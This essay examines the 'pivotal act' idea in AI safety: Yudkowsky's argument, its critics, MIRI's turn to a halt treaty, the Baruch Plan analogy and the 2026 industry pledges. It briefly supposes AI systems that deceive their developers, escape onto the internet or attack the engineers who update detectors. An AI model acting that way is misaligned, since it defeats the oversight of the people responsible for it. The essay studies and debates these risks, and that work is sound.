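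Since about 2021, researchers have used "pivotal" only for events that secure a win outright or drastically raise the chance of one. They stopped using it for disasters as well because the easiest pivotal act may be very hard if it has to save the world, but much easier if destroying the world also counts.

The definition is more useful for rejecting projects than for choosing actions. Nobody can check an act's effects a billion years from now, so people have to judge whether it would drastically raise the chance of success, and they can disagree about that as much as about anything else in the field.

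### Whether small gains add up

In the card analogy, raising the share of good aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, and raising it from 50% to 51% is not. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a good ace by about 1.04, while going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81, which takes about 110 improvements of the smaller size. If a few hundred people each made one of these small improvements, and enough of them didn't overlap, together they would raise the share from 10% to 90% without anyone performing a pivotal act.

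Kulveit, who later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objects along these lines in the discussion of Raemon's LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. He mostly rejects the assumption that small changes don't add up. Raemon replies that people have to get out of what MIRI calls the acute risk period, when AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't achieve this even if people carried out all of them.

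Who is right depends on whether the risk falls by an equal amount each time a company stops, or only once every capable company has stopped. In the second case, persuading nine companies out of ten achieves little until someone persuades the tenth. Raemon thinks the all-or-nothing view may be unnecessary, but he wants plans that could work, either alone or together with others. This is a better test of a project than the size of its own gain, because a modest project can pass it by supplying a missing part of a larger plan.

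Yudkowsky's main example of an act that small gains can't replace is uploading researchers, or copying their minds onto computers. He imagines an AI that can't model human minds in detail but can build molecular-scale machines. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which would let them do a century of alignment research in under four days. The copies might still fail, but Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because they would no longer be in a race.

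In one year, the fifty copies would do 500,000 years of work. An ordinary research programme would need 50,000 people to match that in a decade, and they would still have only ten years for work that has to happen in sequence. So there are some advantages that many small contributions cannot provide. The example also shows that a pivotal act can have demanding prerequisites, since the operators must already have an AI they can trust with molecular engineering.

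### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that a pivotal act is necessary, as part of a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Soon after one developer is able to build AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to as well.
2. Persuasion won't stop them all.
3. No act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop them.
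4. The first developer therefore needs a limited but powerful act, and an AI aligned well enough to carry it out.

Yudkowsky's standard for "well enough" is a less than 50% chance that the AI kills more than a billion people in doing the job. This standard makes sense only if the alternative is nearly certain extinction. He thinks it is, because developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try and aren't on course to do so.

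His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the processors that companies use to train AI. He uses it to test alignment proposals, as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, and doesn't recommend actually doing it. He thinks a method that couldn't align an AI capable of something on that scale won't prevent the next company from destroying the world. He chose an example he could honestly disown because every real candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable. He is candid about this, but critics still have to judge the plan without being told its central step.

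### Whether persuasion could stop the others

The first premise is alarming only if the other developers' systems would probably be catastrophic. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disputes that they would be in an interview with Wiblin. He sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will have catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

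This disagreement affects how much persuasion can achieve. Suppose five rivals each build one system. If each system has an independent 95% chance of causing a catastrophe, persuading two of the rivals to stop still leaves a catastrophe practically certain. If each has a 10% chance, persuading two to stop lowers the risk of at least one catastrophe from about 41% to 27%. Persuading only some developers to stop looks useless to Yudkowsky largely because he is so pessimistic about alignment.

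He supports the second premise by arguing that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so increasingly weak actors will become able to build dangerous AI. He expects five more actors to have the capability within two years of the first. If the largest companies all held back, they would only postpone the problem unless progress in hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, 2022) collects the responses of eight members of the team, who gave their own views rather than the company's. They disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One thought that cooperation among Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least buy time. Another thought cooperation was unlikely but noted that extreme things can happen in global politics in extreme enough circumstances.

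In a 2022 essay, Critch accepted the premises that AGI could cause extinction and that one of the other projects would probably build an unsafe one if the world let them all continue. But he denied that the first developer must therefore shut the others down itself. He argued that a company approaching AGI will develop surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation before anyone has an AI that could stop rivals by force.

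One reader of Critch's essay described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A developer with more political support needs a less powerful AI, and a less powerful AI is easier to align and test. That seems right, and it makes the second premise a matter of degree. It leaves open whether regulators would act in time, or could reach a developer in a country that doesn't want to regulate.

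### Whether a weaker act could be enough

An AI can easily be made safe by making it able to do almost nothing. Arbital's entry gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky's third premise is that anything able to stop every other AGI project is far too capable to be safe for this reason. People can't stop the other projects now because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI would therefore have to do something that people couldn't work out how to do, and an AI that capable wouldn't be safe through weakness. He adds that people have looked for an act that would suffice and that a weak AI could perform, and haven't found one.

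The argument leaves out AI that is far better than people at one useful task but can't take over the world. For example, an AI might design a way to verify what a data centre is doing. Human engineers could check the design, and governments could use it to enforce a deal they wouldn't otherwise trust. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly expected that narrow AI could help people cooperate, and another thought there might be an engineering solution that doesn't require deploying AI. Yudkowsky also claims that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. One of the researchers replied that checking an output is easier than producing it.

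Other members of the team accepted the third premise conditionally. One agreed if a pivotal act means a discrete, powerful action that overturns the whole situation, and another agreed if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from being built. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the act has to achieve. A verification method wouldn't stop anyone by itself, and Yudkowsky's stock reply to modest proposals is that another company would still destroy the world six months later. This is a good reply to someone who has the method but no deal to enforce with it.

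The third premise also counts against Yudkowsky's own plan. If only an AI that could kill everyone is strong enough for the act, then attempting the act could kill everyone. He admits this, and compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its builders keep it stable. Confining it to a single job is hard because abilities carry over between tasks, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

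Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone when its developer attempts the act, and the act otherwise ends the danger. The attempt more than halves the risk of catastrophe if that risk would otherwise be 95%, but doubles it if it would otherwise be 20%. Serious researchers give estimates above and below 40%, so the developer would have to decide whom to believe.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

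Krakovna's colleagues rejected the claim that a pivotal act is necessary more than most others on Yudkowsky's list. They agreed that the acute risk period has to end, but not that a few people have to end it with one unilateral action. One of them thought the situation was closer to the reverse. In this colleague's view, a tiny group wants to build an enormously ambitious AGI, while most of the world would prefer more limited systems that still produce a great deal of wealth, so the task is to represent that majority and get the tiny group to stop. According to Fortune (2025), the strategy DeepMind described in April 2025 concentrated on preventing misuse and identifying dangerous capabilities early.

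Critch's other objection applies even if nobody carries out the act. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to work with other organisations in good faith. As the company grows, the "us against the world" attitude leads employees to distrust colleagues whose opinions sound like an outsider's. If the company obtains a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

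Rivals will probably find out about a company's plan for a pivotal act, since employees change jobs. They may then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and so race harder and take more risks. If a hypothetical plan has a 5% chance of being carried out and would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, it reduces the risk by one point in expectation. If the racing and mistrust it causes add two points, the company raises the risk by one point overall.

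Defenders can reply that AI companies already race and distrust one another, so the extra harm may be small. But a company that expects a competitor to destroy its hardware has more to fear than one that expects only to lose customers.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country develops one recklessly, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan this. An AI company that attacked others' property would be frightening in itself, and the AI that helped plan the attack might be deceiving the company.

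### A tidy problem in place of a messy one

Kulveit would prefer people to stop using the term "pivotal act" altogether. In a comment on Raemon's post, he calls the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Reducing AI risk is complicated and ambiguous. Planning one spectacular act is a clearer problem, and people can brainstorm stories about it, but Kulveit thinks it is harder to solve. He challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

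Kulveit's alternative model is a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. A heroic team of firefighters might still save the plant in some emergencies, but most of its safety comes from these other measures. He expects the same of AI. He also thinks that as AI systems become more powerful, developers will have growing commercial reasons to align them, because aligned systems perform better, though he doesn't claim that these reasons will be enough.

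Rob Bensinger, who has long explained and defended MIRI's views, replies that AGI destroys the world by default and that the world won't move smoothly from 2022 to a wonderful future without major deliberate actions. He argues that general rules about complex systems don't help if AGI is an exception, because no one can learn from the rules that it is. The lack of past pivotal acts proves little, he adds, because AGI is new. And a concrete plan may seem harder than a vague one only because its flaws are easier to see.

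The last point is a fair warning to anyone who favours broad work, but Kulveit answers that Bensinger conflates two claims. Kulveit finds it highly implausible that no gradual route to safety exists, but plausible that the world won't take such a route without deliberate effort. The second claim supports a great deal of work on AI safety without supporting a pivotal act.

The power plant is a helpful comparison for a single developer, which can add as many safety layers as it likes, but it fits the whole industry less well. If five companies run careful plants and a sixth removes its safety systems to save money, the layers at the first five don't protect anyone from the sixth. Bensinger is right that something has to deal with the sixth company, but it could be a regulator instead of one of the other five.

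### How much time an act would buy

Raemon wrote his post because he saw people using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone doesn't satisfy the definition, since the danger returns when the delay ends. Another participant in the discussion points out that a delay can still be pivotal when combined with a second project that secures the future. If that project will succeed provided that humanity survives for six more years, a six-year delay is enough. When someone raised this with people who used the term loosely, they seemed not to have realized that a second project was necessary.

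The harder the remaining work is, the longer the delay must be. If researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving alignment, a two-year delay gives them about a 10% chance, ten years about 40%, and fifty years about 92%. The people most convinced that a pivotal act is necessary also tend to think that alignment is very hard, so by their own assumptions a short delay wouldn't achieve much. Some of them therefore prefer acts that would delay other projects for as long as necessary.

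*A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* argues that a limited AI might leave little time even if it stopped every competitor for good and removed all outside pressure. The people in control may be impatient, or afraid that their own coalition will break up, and so feel that they must quickly choose the goals of a far more powerful successor AI.

In a later comment, the same writer describes a man called Dave, whose AI permanently shuts down all competing projects with the UN Security Council's approval. Voters around the world must then quickly choose the successor AI's goals. All but one of the proposals would turn out well. The exception has a flaw in how it combines people's wishes, which would be obvious once pointed out. If nobody notices in time and that proposal wins, people live long and pleasant lives, but humanity dies out over a few dozen generations.

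The details are fanciful, but it is true that defeating its rivals doesn't automatically make a group patient. The writer concludes that people should study now which goals would be safe to give such a successor, because they may not have time later.

One reader objected to the post's title because something that doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Another replied that the fifty uploaded researchers count as a pivotal act under the original definition, even though they might fail. The writer then retitled the post, and the new title begins *Shutting down all competing AI projects* and doesn't mention pivotal acts. Specialists' disagreement over whether shutting down every competing project counts as a pivotal act suggests that efforts to protect the term's meaning have had limited success.

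### Who would hold the power

A developer that could stop every other AI project could probably do many other things that nobody had agreed to. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI goes out of control. If he is right, a pivotal act could succeed technically and still leave one of the main dangers in place, because the developer would hold that power.

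One commenter who dislikes the idea but fears it may become necessary proposes keeping any such act as narrow as possible. Whoever performs it will be extremely tempted to reshape the world to fit their politics, so they should leave the political system alone except where AI safety requires a change. This is good advice, but nobody could enforce it, because the actor would have just shown that it can overpower anyone who tries.

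MIRI's leaders saw part of this problem. MIRI (2017) warned that anyone who rushed to impose one idea of the best long-run future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It wanted the pivotal act to bring about a stable period in which people could take their time. It also thought the project responsible would need trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and it did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

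These requirements are about character, so outsiders can't easily check whether they are met, or act if the leaders change. Government authorisation would be a better safeguard because the developer would then be accountable to someone else. But a developer with time to get several governments to agree also has time to ask them to regulate its rivals, as Critch proposes.

A defender can answer that an illegitimate act is better than human extinction. If all three of Yudkowsky's premises are true, that answer is hard to dispute. But a company that acted on them and was wrong would have attacked its competitors, and possibly other countries, for nothing.

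### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. The table follows the account by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

| Period | Main effort |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Speed up smarter-than-human AI, in the belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| From about 2003 | Work on alignment, after Yudkowsky decided that this belief was completely wrong |
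| About 2006–2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Study the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents |
| 2017–2020 | Try new alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Look for better plans and explain MIRI's views |
| From 2023 | Put policy and public communication first |

The 2017 account contains MIRI's fullest institutional statement of the pivotal act plan, though it doesn't use the term. MIRI's leaders reasoned backwards from a good long-run outcome, asking at each step what would most likely lead to it. Humanity would need a stable period for reflection, which would require first ending the acute risk period. That would take some new technology, which AGI would probably be the first to supply. The AGI should have only the capabilities needed for this, because each extra one makes alignment harder. Its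 developers would need a technological lead, tight security and a detailed understanding of how the system worked. They would have that understanding only if earlier researchers had steered the field towards designs that people can understand, which MIRI hoped to help with.

Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what would surprise MIRI least if things went well, and that MIRI's own work concerned only the last step.

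This way of planning can overlook less likely routes to success where extra effort might do more good. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 5%, and 3 of those 5 percentage points come from a careful project with a technological lead. That project is then the most likely explanation of success, but the chance of succeeding that way is still only 3%. MIRI did acknowledge that other routes deserved some resources.

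In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

Bourgon gives two reasons for the turn to policy. MIRI's staff had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. The public had also taken the danger more seriously than they expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how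 likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI therefore began working for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy change as its new top priority. By the end of that year, MIRI was setting up several new teams for the strategy and had just over two years of financial reserves (MIRI, 2024). Scher and colleagues' treaty draft followed in 2025, and in May 2026 Bourgon discussed the case for an agreement on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

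These reasons concern feasibility. In terms of Yudkowsky's argument, MIRI became more hopeful that governments could stop every developer, and less hopeful that the first developer could align an AI in time to stop the others. Even so, Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. Someone who agreed that policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but thought another plan had at least as good a chance, would have no reason to follow MIRI.

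One MIRI member dissented in a note to the announcement. They thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years.

The halt also resembles the older plan in that it is meant to end the acute risk period and needs a second stage. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps through uploading, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes intelligence enhancement on that scale. Several readers of Bourgon's announcement doubted this stage. One thought uploading was many decades away, so the halt would have to last at least that long. Another feared that even the nicest person, if made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective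 years, might destroy everyone else by accident.

MIRI wants governments that aren't ready for a halt to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must. This is close to the emergency capability that Critch recommended in 2022, and governments rather than an AI company would control it.

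## Pivotal processes and agreements: many actors, one outcome

An off switch run by governments would depend on many institutions, whereas MIRI once expected a single developer to end the danger. Critch (2022) names this difference in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. A company, state or AI system that causes such a change alone performs a pivotal act, while many institutions that each do part of the work carry out a pivotal process.

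Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is much more secure. The system also includes a network of emitters ready to disable any machines that appear to be running rogue AI with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. A single institution could impose the system on the world, or one company could design the emitters, others could build them, and each state could install them on its own territory. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would make the world safe, because his subject is how people would create it.

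He claims that the distributed route is safer because institutions can make the change piece by piece, without transforming the whole world at once. He also claims that it is more practical, because it doesn't alarm outsiders as a company planning to overpower its rivals would, and it doesn't need staff willing to attack other people's property. He admits that coordinating many actors is difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

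Whether many actors are more likely to succeed than one depends on how many of them can fail without the whole effort failing. Suppose ten states each have an independent 80% chance of installing their part of the system. If any seven are enough, the chance of success is about 88%. If all ten are needed, it is about 11%. The immune system looks closer to needing all ten, because a rogue AI could move to computers in the one state without emitters.

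### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the first comment under the essay. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected that the honest answer was a world dictatorship. He wrote that he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. A proposal can easily sound milder if its author leaves the enforcement vague, but nobody can tell whether it is milder until the author explains how it would be enforced.

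Other commenters tried to fill them in. One, who had worked on hardware and software systems for years, thought that a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a different warhead. If the system was in the United States and located a suspected rogue AI in Russia, it would be firing a missile at Russia. Another commenter saw four ways to build the detector, all of them bad:

- If it is imprecise and quick to react, it shuts down nearly every computer.
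- If it is imprecise and slow to react, it misses the rogue AI.
- If it is precise but nobody updates it, it has to recognise AI systems that didn't exist when engineers built it.
- If it is precise and engineers keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the engineers or their updates.

Even a very good detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If it checked a billion computers and raised a false alarm for one in a million, it would wrongly target a thousand machines in each round.

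So Yudkowsky was right that this example needs about as much coercion as a pivotal act, but he didn't show that every distributed plan does. Who holds the power also matters, even when the amount of force is the same. A developer that controls every emitter can use them for any purpose, but if ten states each control their own, any of them can refuse to take part. Critch gave good reasons to avoid unilateral plans but no example of a distributed outcome that is both sufficient and within reach. One reader made this complaint, adding that the outcome of the usual pivotal act is at least clear, since nobody else would have the hardware to build AGI.

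Bensinger also argued that "safer" has two meanings. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests harmed many more people. Likewise, a company that gives up on pivotal acts might be less likely to cause a catastrophe without making one less likely overall. He estimated a 2–5% chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process. A commenter on the other side gave the same range for a deliberately planned pivotal act.

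### What would count as success

Critch sets aside whether his example would be enough. The research group Convergence Analysis starts with that question instead. By an AI governance endgame it means a situation in which AI poses only a negligible existential risk, either permanently or until people have had time to plan the long-term future with care. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. (The term comes from military planning.) It has to pass five tests:

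1. The endgame keeps the risk negligible for a very long time.
2. It leaves humanity free to choose among many futures later.
3. The strategy could plausibly work.
4. It tells people what to do, which "getting lucky" does not.
5. The theory holds up across different scenarios, such as fast and slow takeoff, if necessary by prescribing a different strategy for each.

The first test is needed because small yearly risks accumulate. In a companion post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis notes that a 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century, so the yearly risk should keep falling. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 18%. But the group's standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is looser than the word "negligible" suggests. With an expected time of 1,000 years,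 there is still nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe each century.

Convergence Analysis considers three theories of victory. One is an international moratorium on AI above some level of capability. Another is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI or AI-assisted agency with the power to stop all others, which one developer or a group of states could create. The last is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. While it is unclear which is best, the group suggests favouring work that supports several of them, such as raising public awareness. If little such work exists, it suggests committing fully to one theory or a few compatible ones.

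### MIRI's draft agreement

The moratorium has the most detailed plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, when hardly anyone had written a concrete text. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its fifteen articles.

| | What states agree to | How others check |
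|---|---|---|
| Training | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and no post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22, and a joint technical body can pause it |
| Chips | Owners move all but small clusters into monitored facilities | Officials track production, power use and sales, and make inspections at short notice |
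| Research | Nobody does research that would greatly advance general AI, cut the computing power it needs or make training harder to detect | Officials interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence services |
| Withdrawal | A state gives 12 months' notice | The other members make sure that it doesn't leave with the means to build superintelligence |

The training limit is low enough that companies could train nothing close to the current frontier, though they could keep running the models they already had. About 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The draft also allows narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues expect the halt may have to last decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work.

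Chips are the easiest part to monitor because a few companies dominate the supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from ASML. Research is much harder to monitor, but the draft needs a ban on it because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that trend continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one after about two and a half years. Within five years, a single home computer could be over the limit. A breakthrough like the transformer architecture, which delivered about two years' worth of progress at once, could bring that date forward.

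*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a policy stops working. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping anyone from acquiring uncontrolled computing power, finding whatever already exists outside the regime, and keeping computing power inside the regime from escaping. The draft covers all three, but each gets harder as dangerous AI needs less hardware.

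*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking a research ban, but leaves open which research governments should prohibit. Scher and colleagues are encouraged that few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. But the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons in breach of a treaty it had signed, and Western intelligence didn't detect the programme for most of that time.

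### States that stay out

The coalition would first try to attract other states by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would also stop the export of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in an emergency, and explain their actions publicly. The agreement requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others, but doesn't oblige any member to attack.

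Yudkowsky is as frank here as he asks others to be. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should warn its leaders that the great powers are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons. He thinks North Korea probably wouldn't respond with a nuclear attack, and he would accept the risk that it might. He wants the use of force to be predictable so that nobody has to use it. By contrast, he rejects individual violence against AI companies, partly because it wouldn't work, as rivals would buy the chips and hire the researchers.

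A threat like this deters other states only if they believe that the United States and China would both risk nuclear war over a building whose contents neither could fully inspect, and that both would still be willing to do so in twenty years.

### Objections to the agreement

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the most direct moral objection. It argues that a global pause is unlikely to achieve its aims, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Such a tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so people can compare its risk directly with that of AI takeover. An agreement that lowered the risk of takeover by ten percentage points would be well worth having if it raised the risk of tyranny by four, but not if it raised it by twelve. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries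 a greater risk of tyranny too, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good argument against the present course, but a weaker one against a shorter pause or tighter national regulation.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is far more intrusive. This is a strong reason to prepare early, but it doesn't settle whether governments should stop everything now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares defend their call for an immediate treaty much less fully than their claims about the danger.

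Others doubt that a treaty would work inside the states that matter most. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a different proposal, *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI. The post concludes that the plan, which starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, might well struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works.

### Many signatures, one negotiation

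The draft agreement is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since legislatures, inspectors, chip makers and intelligence services in many countries would do part of the work. But its causal path is still narrow, because nearly all its benefit depends on one negotiation between two governments, and either can end it by refusing. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing and their decisions are independent, the chance of a deal is 36%, regardless of how many smaller states want to sign.

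The same weakness continues after the signing. The agreement's governing council decides by unanimous consensus, so each of the two governments has a veto. As algorithms improve, the technical body will need to lower the training limits. Its director can do so in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either government could therefore let the limits become useless by vetoing reductions, without leaving the agreement.

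MIRI tries to reduce this dependence by dividing the plan into stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. Next, they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. Only then would they negotiate verifiable limits. The early stages have some value even if the countries never reach the last one.

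### The Baruch Plan

Governments have attempted something similar once before. From 1945 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, and scientists knew this would not last. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr had tried to bring about an understanding with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. He got President Roosevelt interested, but according to Convergence Analysis the attempt failed after a disastrous meeting with Churchill, to whom Roosevelt deferred.

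In March 1946 a group of American officials and experts, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it harsher by adding swift punishment for violators that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

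Baruch presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. The Soviet government also objected to intrusive inspections and to losing its veto over punishment.

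At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the vote achieved nothing. The two sides kept negotiating until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as *You need to know about the Baruch plan* recounts.

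*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government that expected the Soviet Union to refuse the plan could vote for it without expecting to give anything up.

### Using the monopoly

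Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. Soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed what would be called a pivotal act in the terms used for AI. He wrote that the Americans could insist on disarmament everywhere except in their own country and among close allies. If "one or two wars were necessary", he expected them to be short and end in a decisive American victory. An international authority would then control all uranium and nuclear weapons.

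Einstein considered the same option, which he called preventive war, and rejected it. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested that bombs alone could make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States would have to invade across Europe and Asia, leaving Western Europe in ruins, and then police the Soviet Union for generations. He preferred to offer the Soviet government a place in a world federation and keep the offer open if it refused.

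Foresight was the best met of the four conditions for relying on a decisive event. Scientists predicted the arms race, and the Americans knew that their monopoly was temporary. The missing condition was that someone be in a position to change the result. Baruch had a written proposal, a forum and the support of most delegations, but he couldn't make the Soviet government accept inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and Gromyko couldn't make the Americans disarm first. Russell's plan failed the same condition for military reasons. Its effect probably wouldn't have lasted either, since a defeated Soviet Union would still have had its physicists.

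It is less clear that the outcome depended on these talks. An arms race followed their failure, but there has been no nuclear war in the eighty years since. That record is only mildly reassuring, because even if the risk were 1% a year, there would be a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years.

### Where the analogy breaks

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, some of which make an agreement easier to reach and others harder. If leaders come to believe that a superintelligence might escape from the state that built it, each of them has a selfish reason to stop. Truman and Stalin had no such reason, because a bomb doesn't escape. The two leading countries in AI are also only months apart, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, whereas a ban in 1946 would have left the United States as the only country that had built a bomb.

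Other differences make an agreement harder. Civilians gave up little under a ban on nuclear weapons, but a ban on more capable AI would mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. Thieves can copy a trained model but not an enrichment plant. Everyone in 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may do no such visible harm before governments try to control them.

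The great powers failed to agree even with that evidence in front of them, which is a reason not to expect fear alone to produce a treaty. The dispute in 1946 was largely about who would have to trust whom first, and better verification could help most with this problem. If each side could confirm from the first day what the other's chips were doing, they would have much less reason to argue about who goes first.

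### The attempts of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Musk posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to any of the steps. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

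Anthropic and OpenAI accepted evaluation, the step a company can take without its rivals. An evaluator may discover a danger that managers would rather overlook, so evaluation is useful even if only one company allows it. Neither company promised to coordinate on pace, where a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It includes two companies whose leaders had been less enthusiastic about Amodei's proposal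 or had promised nothing, but it commits companies to less. The signatories didn't agree on what would happen if an auditor reported that a company had broken its own rules.

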